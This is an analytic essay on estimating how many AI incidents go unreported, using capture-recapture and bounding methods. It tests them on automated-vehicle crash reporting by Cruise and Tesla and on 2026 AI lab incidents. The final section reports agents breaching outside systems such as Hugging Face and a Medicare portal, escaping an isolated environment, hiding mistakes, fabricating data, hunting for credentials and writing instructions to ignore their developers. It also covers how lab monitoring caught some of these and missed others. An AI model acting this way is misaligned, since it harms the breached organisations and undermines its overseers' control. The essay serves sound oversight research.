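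The researchers then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, since doctors mostly tested those with symptoms or a known contact. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative had been infected. About 19.5% of tests were positive, so at most 0.195 + 0.4 × 0.805, or 51.7%, of tested people had been infected. The same limit applied to untested people, so the range for the whole state became 0.1% to 51.7%. Assuming that tested people were typical would have raised the lower bound to about 28%, but nobody had reason to believe they were.

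*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, found tighter ranges by assuming a limit on how much more likely infected people were to be tested than others, but this assumption made the ranges somewhat less credible.

The same steps work for the invented company from the capture-recapture example. Its own list has 120 incidents, a press list has 80, and 40 are on both. Suppose reviewers also read a random sample of 5,000 of the company's million records for the year and find no incidents, which gives a 95% ceiling of 600 incidents. Each row of this table includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

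| Assumption added | Total incidents | Missing from both lists |
|---|---|---|
| The listed incidents are genuine and correctly matched | 160 or more | 0 or more |
| Every incident left a record that the audit could have sampled, and reviewers would have recognised it | 160–600 | 0–440 |
| Being on one list doesn't make an incident less likely to be on the other | 240–600 | 80–440 |
| The lists are independent, and at most half of all incidents are unlistable | 240–480 | 80–320 |
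| No incidents are unlistable | 240 | 80 |

The first two assumptions alone support only a range of 160 to 600 incidents. The single figure of 240 needs all five. The weakest is probably the limit on unlistable incidents, because nothing in the lists supports "at most half" over "at most three-quarters". But if the lists are independent, there are 240 listable incidents, so the audit's upper limit of 600 total incidents means that at most 60% are unlistable.

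The ranges from the lists don't account for random error. The 95% interval for the two-list estimate ran from about 197 to 279, and including it would widen the fourth row to 197–558. Combining several ceilings also increases the risk of error. If a researcher uses the lowest of three 95% ceilings, the chance that it is too low could be as high as 15%.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, applied partial identification to three overlapping samples of people who inject drugs in Brussels. The samples contained 306 different people, and assuming independence gave an estimated total of 439. The researchers thought that the samples were positively dependent, partly because treatment centres had helped to recruit the first people in the fieldwork sample. When they allowed odds ratios between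 1 and 10 for each pair of samples, the 95% interval was 436 to 1,310. When they also allowed negative dependence of the same strength, it was 306 to 1,311. Ruling out negative dependence therefore raised the lower limit by 130 but barely changed the upper limit, which depended on the maximum odds ratio.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests applying Manski's bounds to AI incident databases to test whether more automation leads to more harm. The bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. The paper doesn't estimate that share, so its proposal can't give the size of the undercount.

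### Sources with the same blind spot

Estimates from different sources can agree closely and still be too low if the sources all miss the same incidents. Suppose that an AI system causes 1,000 incidents but the victims notice only 200 of them. Complaints, lawsuits and public posts each include a random half of those 200. Any two of these lists then have 100 incidents each and about 50 in common, so each pair gives an estimate of about 100 × 100 / 50 = 200. The other 800 incidents are missing from all three lists because an incident is recorded there only if the victim notices it.

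Trout and colleagues repeated their analysis leaving out each set of figures in turn, and each pair, and the incident-to-use ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. This shows that no single source is responsible for the result, but it doesn't rule out a bias common to all of them, such as missing failures inside businesses that neither sue nor talk to the press.

A source that reaches different people can expose an underestimate. In Brussels, the fieldwork sample and the crisis shelter's records alone gave an estimate of 272 people, but those two sources and the treatment centres' records had together counted 306. The treatment centres had recorded people whom the other two sources tended to miss.

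### When the prior decides the answer

Bayesian methods produce a single distribution instead of a range. The researcher starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible value before seeing the data, and then uses the data to update it. This works well when the data are informative, but lists contain no information about incidents that could never be listed.

Suppose two researchers agree the company had 240 listable incidents. One thinks companies conceal little and considers any unlistable share from 0% to 20% equally likely. The other distrusts companies and considers any share from 30% to 70% equally likely.

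| | Trusting prior | Distrustful prior |
|---|---|---|
| Unlistable share | 0–20% | 30–70% |
| Median estimate of the total | 267 | 480 |
| 95% interval | 241–298 | 348–774 |
| Median after a clean audit of 5,000 records | about 265 | about 415 |

The two intervals don't overlap, although both researchers used the same lists. Longer lists would make the figure of 240 more precise but would never make the researchers' estimates agree. The clean audit brings the estimates somewhat closer, because a clean result is less likely if there were many incidents, and a larger audit would bring them closer still.

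A reader who sees only "480, with a 95% interval of 348 to 774" could easily mistake the second researcher's opinion of companies for a finding, so researchers should publish results for several priors, including one that a sceptic would choose. In their reanalysis of the Kosovo data, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues kept their priors fixed and varied the assumed dependence between lists, so that readers could see the effect of that assumption alone.

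### When there is no useful ceiling

Without a random audit or a justifiable limit on the share of unlistable incidents, researchers can justify only a minimum estimate. The upper limit can also be lost when the missing assumption looks minor. Sun and colleagues replaced their limits on the odds ratios with a limit on how far the three-way interaction between samples could depart from zero. Even with the smallest departure they tested, one of their two methods gave no finite upper limit. The other gave an upper limit of 2,057 people, nearly seven times the number counted.

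For AI incidents as a whole, the 9,001 in the merged databases provide a lower bound, but no one has drawn a random sample covering all the ways people use AI, and no register covers most of the possible harms.

Some statisticians would consider such a wide range worthless. William Cochran and two colleagues proposed worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers in 1954, but by 1977 he thought they gave values too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data can establish, and he calls giving a precise estimate that conceals this "incredible certitude".

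A wide range can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose an inspection scheme would prevent all of the company's incidents and cost as much as the harm from 100 of them. The floor of 160 would justify the scheme, even without a ceiling. If the scheme instead cost as much as the harm from 1,000 incidents, the audit's ceiling of 600 would justify rejecting it.

If the scheme costs the equivalent of 300 incidents, the range of 160 to 600 doesn't show whether it is worth adopting. Manski recommends choosing the option whose worst mistake is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. If there were only 160 incidents, the scheme would waste the equivalent of 140. If there were 600 and the regulator did nothing, the loss would be equivalent to 300, so the rule favours the scheme. Without the audit, the possible loss from doing nothing would have no upper limit, and the rule would favour the scheme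 however much it cost.

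## Test on automated vehicles, where some reporting is compulsory

Automated vehicles are the best test case for these methods because several parties keep records of the same crashes. Companies must report many crashes to regulators, police attend the serious ones, insurers receive claims, and California collects figures on miles driven. A crash has a definite time and place, so researchers can match records of it far more easily than records of bad advice from a chatbot.

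US rules distinguish two kinds of system. An automated driving system, like the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, which includes Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving", steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. A taxi company usually learns of a crash quickly because it runs its own fleet, but a carmaker has to find out about crashes in cars it may have sold years ago.

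### What companies must report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers crashes in which the vehicle's driving automation system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

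| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
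| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | Same, if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

Earlier versions required some reports within one day. They also covered Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow-away, and crashes of automated driving systems that caused any property damage, however small. The law firm Sidley described the 2025 changes as significantly easing some of the obligations in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. If 30% of a carmaker's Level 2 reports had been for tow-aways alone, its Level 2 count would have fallen by 30% in June 2025 without any change in how its cars drove.

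A company has to report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which can be an unverified claim from a news article, a customer or a lawsuit. It has no duty to report a crash it never hears about. Fines for late or false reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs until April 2028. In 2026 NHTSA asked for a three-year renewal of its approval to collect the reports.

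California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collects its own reports. Companies that test automated vehicles in the state have had to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Companies with a permit for full commercial deployment did not have to, although the DMV received crash data anyway, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). New rules adopted on April 28, 2026 extend the requirement to all permit holders and keep it in place even if the federal requirement ends. Some provisions took effect at once and others would follow over the coming months, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

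The new rules also require reports of "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. Until now the DMV has learned of these only through social media and the news. In 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority counted them from emergency calls, but thought it was seeing only a fraction, since most of the reported stops happened late at night when few people were around to notice. Once companies file these reports, researchers could compare them with emergency calls, which would make a good capture-recapture test because a passer-by who calls 911 doesn't depend on the company for information.

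### News reports against compulsory reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether the AIID follows the same trends as California's collision reports. They found 75 autonomous vehicle incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025. Their comparison covered January 2019 to February 2025, which they describe as 85 months. Each month had 0 to 4 incidents in the AIID and 0 to 22 collisions in the DMV reports.

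The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. To allow for slow reporting, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. At a lag of two months, the correlation reached its highest value, 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", according to the level and trend of the counts. They did this separately for each source. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 of 85, when chance alone would give 9.7%, or about eight. Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses this as a share of the greatest possible improvement over chance:

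κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, but κ could not have come close to 1 in this comparison. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, which put those months in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series had no months in that phase, so the two sources disagreed in all 46. Even if they had agreed in the other 39 months, κ would have been only about 0.40.

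The paper's figures are not fully consistent. The researchers count 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but there are 74. They also give the lowest monthly number of collisions as zero but write that every month had at least one. Correcting these errors would probably not turn such weak agreement into strong agreement.

Small monthly counts explain part of the low correlation. Suppose that collisions average eight a month with a standard deviation of five, and that each has the same 10% chance of reaching the AIID. The correlation would then be only about 0.5, even with a constant reporting probability, because chance would determine which collisions were included. The actual correlation is much lower, so either the reporting probability varied or the two sources covered different events.

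The DMV and the AIID recorded different events. The DMV's figures cover collisions in California, including trivial ones. The AIID covers newsworthy harm anywhere, and the 75 incidents include Tesla crashes under human supervision, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and a case linking the navigation app Waze to a wildfire. So the ratio of the two counts is not a reporting probability. It doesn't measure concealment either, because the companies had reported the collisions to the DMV and journalists didn't write about most of them.

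The comparison is more useful as a warning about trends. Abraham and colleagues searched both series for dates when the typical level changed, and found five in the DMV's data and three in the AIID. Only two of the dates matched, so someone watching the AIID alone would have missed the changes of April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023.

Accounting for mileage did not settle whether the vehicles had become safer. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles to the DMV and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate appeared to fall over that period, but the decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274). The mileage is also the wrong denominator, because it covers only testing in California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere or in ordinary commercial service. Waymo, which has a deployment permit,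 drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no formula can replace people who know the industry. They read the AIID's reports and, without using the DMV's data, identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads and Cruise's expansion in 2022 and withdrawal in 2023. But they appear to have tried this after making the comparison, so it's weak evidence that a panel without the DMV's data would do as well.

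### Correcting for late reports

A recent month nearly always looks safer than it was, because some incident reports have not arrived yet. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting. They use past delays to estimate *F*(*t*), the share of eventual reports that arrive within *t* days, and divide the number of reports received so far by that share.

In the vehicle data, the average delay between an incident and a report was 170 days. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies that half of reports arrive within about 17 days, so a few very late ones account for most of that average. The next table uses their curve to correct a month with three recorded incidents. (They applied the correction only to the most recent six months.)

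| Days since the incidents | Share of eventual reports received | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 59% | 5.1 |
| 90 | 74% | 4.1 |
| 180 | 82% | 3.7 |
| 365 | 88% | 3.4 |

Nowcasting can't recover incidents that are never reported, because it relies on reporting delays, which can be measured only for reported incidents. If *N* incidents occur and a share *p* of them are ever reported, the count after *t* days is *N* × *p* × *F*(*t*), where *F*(*t*) is the share of those reports that arrive within *t* days. Dividing by *F*(*t*) leaves *N* × *p*, which is still less than *N*. For example, if 100 crashes happen, companies eventually report 40, and 24 of those reports arrive in the first month, the correction gives 24 / 0.6 = 40 and still misses the other 60 crashes.

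The correction for late reports also fails if the delays change. Suppose a carmaker normally files 90% of its reports within a month, but then a fault in its data system delays half of them for much longer. Out of 100 crashes, the regulator receives 45 reports in the first month and corrects the figure to 45 / 0.9 = 50. When the fault is fixed and the remaining reports arrive together, anyone who counts crashes by report date will wrongly see a surge.

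### The Cruise crash: counted, but not described

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and its staff did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which the company never regained.

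Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in a review that Cruise commissioned, found in January 2024 that staff had intended the video to show officials what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some of them from seeing all of it. Staff did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA.

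The penalties were small for a company of this kind. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits mattered much more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later.

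Most methods for estimating an undercount would not have revealed that Cruise's account left out the dragging. The crash was in the federal data, the DMV's files and the news, so capture-recapture would have counted it as a match. One more serious injury would not stand out against a baseline for the city. Auditors checking a random sample of crash reports would have missed the dragging if they had read only what Cruise wrote, but they would probably have found it if they had watched the original video.

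Comparing different sources' records of the same crash would have been more likely to reveal the movement that Cruise had not mentioned. The DMV found out in roughly this way, when another agency described the movement. Researchers could make such comparisons routinely by matching company reports to hospital, fire department or insurance records and checking whether they agree on the injuries and their severity.

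The AIID would not have helped much with this. Its severity ratings in the study by Abraham and colleagues come from a database field about national security, and place the dragging in a higher category than the deaths caused by a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The paper's list of severe cases also dates the dragging to January 2023, nine months before it happened, so an automatic search for records with similar dates would have missed it.

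The AIID's incident count was misleading as well. It rose slightly in the six months after Cruise stopped operating, while Cruise's collisions in the DMV's data fell almost to zero. The rise could be due to chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to press coverage of the suspension.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's crash reports on August 19, 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of a crash. It had sent many of them in a single batch. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

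NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists 123 crash reports that Tesla may have filed late, about 3% of the nearly 4,000 it had filed by October 2026. For some of the 123, Tesla gave its source as "Other: Internal Data Process Review", which suggests that it found the crashes by reviewing its own records. The letter also mentions possible faults in the modules that send data from the cars to Tesla.

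The explanation determines what kind of undercount this was. If a car never sent its data and nobody else told Tesla, the company had no notice of the crash and didn't conceal it. If the information was on Tesla's computers but no employee had looked at it, the answer is less clear, because the order defines notice as information a company has received in any form. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the date it first had notice of each crash and for a history of failures in its reporting systems.

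The letter also addressed allegations NHTSA had received that Tesla had failed to report crashes customers had told it about, in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was engaged. NHTSA asked Tesla to search its complaints and warranty claims and list every such crash. Each reportable crash that appears in the customer claims but not in Tesla's reports would add one to the minimum count. But Tesla holds the customer records and does the search itself, so the result depends on how thoroughly it looks.

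A separate investigation found more evidence of missing reports. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) described nine crashes in which glare, dust or similar conditions may have affected Tesla's cameras. Tesla did not report one of them, a fatal crash on November 28, 2023, until June 27, 2024. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes that this "could have led to under-reporting" for part of the period, but did not estimate how many crashes were missing.

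The inquiry into late reports still appeared to be open in October 2026, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek is a trade publication critical of Tesla, but its method is useful for identifying fatal crashes. Tesla redacts the written account in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Electrek therefore uses the remaining details, such as the city, month, time and type of car, to match fatal crashes to local news stories.

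By mid-October it had matched nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In one, in Ohio, the news reports didn't identify the car as a Tesla. A database built from news stories would not have counted any of the nine as AI incidents. These cases belong in the group of harms that people know about but don't attribute to AI.

The reports show that the system was engaged, not that it caused the crash. In a Texas case, the car was travelling at 104 mph and police thought the driver might have had a medical emergency. Counting all nine as harm caused by AI would probably give too high a total.

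One of the nine crashes, in New Jersey, was initially missing from the federal data. Electrek had noticed it in the news, and it appeared in NHTSA's next release. Starting from outside records, as Electrek did, is the better test for unreported crashes, because a search that starts from the federal data can find only what Tesla has already reported. US police and transport agencies keep a nearly complete record of fatal crashes, so a researcher could list every one that involved a Tesla and check how many have a federal report. The number without one would be a high upper limit on the missing cases, because in many of those crashes the driver would have been steering unaided, and often only Tesla has the data to show which.

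### Insurance claims and the crashes of human drivers

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't rely on the operator's crash reports. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined liability claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. They found nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers would be expected to have about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

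The true rate is uncertain with only two injury claims, but even the top of the usual 95% range for a count of two, about seven claims, is far below 26. Waymo's good record in its crash reports is therefore unlikely to come mainly from hiding serious crashes that were its fault. The study is limited as an outside check because Waymo helped to write it and liability claims leave out most crashes in which the other driver was to blame. It also compared rates and did not match individual claims to crash reports. An insurer that matched them could count the reportable crashes that a company had left out.

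Comparisons with human drivers have a further problem because human crashes are undercounted too. NHTSA's *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (2023) estimates that police never hear about roughly 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. A robotaxi company, with cameras on every car and a legal duty to report, will record many minor collisions that two human drivers would settle between themselves.

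Suppose police record two property-damage crashes for every million miles that people drive. If they miss 60% of crashes, the true number is five. A robotaxi company that has four such crashes per million miles, and reports all of them, will appear twice as dangerous as human drivers even though its crash rate is 20% lower. Using insurance claims for both reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because a driver may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbour.

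For driver-assistance systems, the bias can go the other way. If a carmaker's customers also have five of these crashes per million miles but its data system detects only one, its cars will appear twice as safe as the human drivers in the police figures, even though their actual crash rates are the same.

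## Test on the AI laboratories' incidents of 2026

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can enter someone else's computers and leave without the owner knowing. Several agents did so in 2026 while AI laboratories were training or testing them. The public knew of only a handful of these cases at the start of September, but laboratories, journalists and governments disclosed many more over the next five weeks. We can therefore check what the estimation methods would have shown before those disclosures.

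### Who found the breaches and who announced them

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Laboratory knew | Victim or authorities knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | By July 21 | By July 16 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | OpenAI's review of its logs | August 11 | September 10 | September 23, from the prime minister |
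| OpenAI agents access bushfire data held by New South Wales | June | OpenAI's review of its logs | September 29 | About October 1 | October 2, from OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Apparently Irregular, an outside testing company | Late July | Unclear | September 18, from the press |

The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, notes that OpenAI took 54 days to discover it, then waited another 30 before emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister announced the breach 13 days after that email.

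The government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

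The 30 days when OpenAI knew about the incident but didn't disclose it count as concealment, whatever the motive. The 54 days before that don't, because nobody at the company had noticed the incident. A strict reporting deadline could have prevented only the 30-day delay.

OpenAI's description of the breach also became more serious. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. But its later statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this after sending the email. As with the Cruise crash, a record based on the first report would have included the incident but understated its severity.

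OpenAI was quicker to report the New South Wales case. It found the access on September 29, a day after publishing its apology to Australia, and told the state government after a 48-hour review. But the access had happened in June, at least 91 days before OpenAI found it.

Gemini's intrusions happened during a hacking exercise run by Irregular. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company, but the company shared its name with a real one, and the test was connected to the internet by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the laboratories involved in late July. Google confirmed the intrusions in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

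By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar cases, but Google had stayed silent for nearly two months. Under Dye's model, one possible explanation is that outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had anything to disclose.

### How OpenAI's known total grew

The figures published between July and October count very different things.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Status |
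|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | 5 | Outside services that OpenAI's agents got into | Confirmed |
| September 16 | 6 | Further cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models | Confirmed, mostly without known harm |
| September 25 | Dozens | Incidents in which OpenAI's agents sent internal data to outside websites | Confirmed, some with harm |
| September 26 | More than 100 | Organizations that OpenAI had notified | Not all breached |
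| September 26 | Tens of thousands | Episodes of unexpected behaviour at OpenAI and Anthropic | Under review |
| October 2 | 6 | Australian government websites whose operators OpenAI had notified | Not all breached |

An organization that OpenAI notified may not have suffered a breach, so dividing the five services known in July by the 100 organizations notified by September would not show that outsiders had seen 5% of the breaches. OpenAI says it notifies organizations even when it isn't clear whether the information was meant to be public, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). One of the Australian notices concerned the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to get around its access controls, and the material they did download appears to have been public.

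The six cases disclosed on September 16 are mostly near misses. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and passed messages between training environments that should have been separate. The earliest case happened in October 2025, about 11 months before the public learned of it. One of the six covered 27 occasions on which a model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers. Another laboratory might have counted those as 27 incidents.

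The tens of thousands of episodes are an even poorer count of harms. According to Parekh's summary of an Axios report, some came from red-teaming, in which laboratories deliberately provoke their models to misbehave, and others happened in the real world. Without a breakdown, the total could include thousands of harmful incidents or only a few dozen.

The list of confirmed harms is much shorter. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users on public websites, and OpenAI said it couldn't notify those users. The agents also caused a shutdown at RubyGems, a service where programmers share code, and gained access to some private data at Hugging Face. OpenAI's review has not found that the Medicare breach exposed patient records, but it did expose internal files, and government staff had to investigate and repair the system. No one has published a total for harms of this kind.

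The totals grew partly because OpenAI was looking harder. It had to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records and was spending more than $500,000 a day on the work. OpenAI was working backwards month by month, so the earliest months could look safest because it had not reached them yet. Late reports usually make the most recent months look safest instead.

Detection of new incidents had also improved. On September 20 an agent escaped its isolated environment, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, although staff took two and a half hours to stop the training. OpenAI says its current monitors would also have caught the Australian activity. If an outsider compared the incidents detected in June and September, the difference would therefore reflect the change in detection as well as any change in how many incidents occurred.

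### What two lists would have shown in early September

The obvious lists to use for capture-recapture are the breaches that laboratories found and the breaches that outsiders found. Both lists were very short at the start of September.

Suppose we take the five services known by July 30 as OpenAI's list. Hugging Face is the only clear entry on the outsiders' list, and it is also one of the five. Chapman's formula then gives:

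*N* = (5 + 1)(1 + 1) / (1 + 1) − 1 = 5

The estimated number of missing cases is zero, and the usual 95% interval has zero width, because every case on the outsiders' list is also on OpenAI's. But the agents had already entered the Medicare portal and accessed the bushfire data in June, so the true number of cases was at least seven.

One new case changes the result a lot. In September the public learned that outside researchers had found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki. Adding the wiki to the outsiders' list only raises the estimate to 6 × 3 / 2 − 1 = 8, with an interval of about 3 to 13. Values below six are impossible, since the two lists already contain six different targets.

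There is also evidence that OpenAI already knew about the wiki. If so, it belongs on both lists, and the estimate becomes 7 × 3 / 3 − 1 = 6. The estimate therefore depends on whether a researcher counts all the cases OpenAI had found or only those it had announced. When a laboratory keeps an incident quiet, the overlap looks smaller and the estimate rises. That is the right direction, but there is no reason to expect the increase to be the right size.

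More cases would not make the lists independent. OpenAI began searching its old records because of the Hugging Face breach, so an outsider's discovery led to many of the company's own. The company also adds outsiders' discoveries to its files once it hears of them. If it adds all of them, every case on the outsiders' list is also on OpenAI's. The overlap then equals the outsiders' list, and the two-list formula always gives the size of OpenAI's list. If OpenAI's list has 100 cases and the outsiders' list has ten, the estimate is 100 × 10 / 10 = 100.

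A better version would use who first noticed each incident and when, and would exclude anything one side learned from the other. OpenAI has at least some of this information. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, a month before telling anyone outside the company.

Incidents also came in clusters. Irregular ran faulty tests that led to breaches by models from several laboratories, and told the laboratories about them at around the same time. Gemini's three intrusions are therefore closer to one observation of how breaches become known than to three independent ones. The same applies to OpenAI's six Australian notices, which came from one company's review of its own logs.

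For these reasons, nobody could have made a useful capture-recapture estimate in early September. The defensible figure was a minimum equal to the number of confirmed breaches. These included OpenAI's five and breaches of at least three organizations' systems by Anthropic's agents. Anthropic disclosed its agents' breaches in July (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*) but did not name the organizations, so a researcher can't check whether any of them also appear on another list.

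### Could victims' records have filled the gap?

Victims' records helped in several cases. Hugging Face discovered the breach of its own systems. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported edits to its wikis by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. The agents had also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

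But a log helps only if someone examines it. Services Australia's staff confirmed the weakness in the Medicare portal within five days of the email, but nothing in the published timeline suggests they noticed the intrusion in the 84 days before the email. An incident like this cannot appear on a list of only what victims report, even if it left traces on the victim's computers.

Other activity was hard to tell apart from ordinary use. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, OpenAI's model used a public mapping tool, but the system also returned internal settings and logs. Staff who saw the requests might reasonably have thought they came from a member of the public looking up crime figures.

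Researchers could get around this by choosing websites at random and searching their logs for agents, instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose Australian governments run 5,000 websites, and investigators check 300 of them without finding an intrusion. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1%, or 50 websites. That limit would be useful to compare with the six that OpenAI had notified, as long as the websites kept full logs from the period.

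The investigators would also have to recognise the agents. They could search for OpenAI's known internet addresses, but at the Institute of Health and Welfare the agents used other companies' browsing and download services, so those visits would appear to come from other addresses. If investigators could recognise only half the intrusions, the ceiling would double to 100 websites.

Measuring excess traffic would be less effective. According to a report based on data from Transluce, OpenAI's agents sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations trade data site between April and June. If the site normally received 50,000 requests a day, or about 4.5 million over the three months, a 1% error in that baseline would be about 45,000 requests, nearly three times as many as the agents sent. Most intrusions need far fewer requests, so they would not visibly change the total.

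### What a random sample of logs would have shown

OpenAI's logs were the most complete record because they covered agents that no victim had noticed. Information Age reports that the company's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", where a run is one attempt by an agent at a task.

Suppose there were 2 billion runs and outside reviewers had read a random 10,000 of them at the start of September. If one run in 1,000 contained some form of deception or rule-breaking, the reviewers would have found about ten examples, enough to show that the six cases disclosed later that month were part of a much larger pattern.

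The same sample would have been almost useless for counting breaches. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent counts as one run, the chance that the sample would include any of them is about 1 in 290. A breach involving only one agent would have had a 1 in 200,000 chance of appearing in the sample. If the reviewers found no breaches, the rule of three would still allow for as many as 600,000 runs with a breach.

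Sampling works better if reviewers first narrow down the records. Suppose only a million of the runs had sent anything to an outside website, and all 700 Hugging Face runs were among them. A sample of 10,000 from that million would contain about seven of the 700, and the chance of it containing none would be less than 1 in 1,000.

The reviewers would have to select those runs from records of actual network traffic. If they had relied on a list of tests that were supposed to have internet access, they would have missed Gemini's intrusions, because Irregular's tests had access by accident. They should also check for breaches in a sample of the runs they had excluded.

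OpenAI's search was a version of that first step, using AI to look for runs in which a model had changed a website or used passwords or other credentials. This is a sensible way to find serious cases, but it can't set an upper limit on their number because it doesn't show how many were missed. For that, OpenAI would need to publish the results of a random check of the records the search discarded. The outside assessors who began work there in the autumn could run such a check only on the records they are allowed to sample.

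Even with a perfect sample, reviewers would be counting runs, and one incident can involve hundreds of them. They would have to group the runs by target and date before estimating the number of incidents. They would also need the victims' help to judge harm. For example, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics from the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department had intended to make available, and reviewers could not determine that from OpenAI's logs.

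### The companies' case

The laboratories have a reasonable defence. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish the six cases, which it did on September 16, and at least some of them would probably never have come to light otherwise. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI released a technical report and let METR investigate. Anthropic published a detailed report on its own agents' breaches. If outsiders judge laboratories only by the number of incidents, one that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search.

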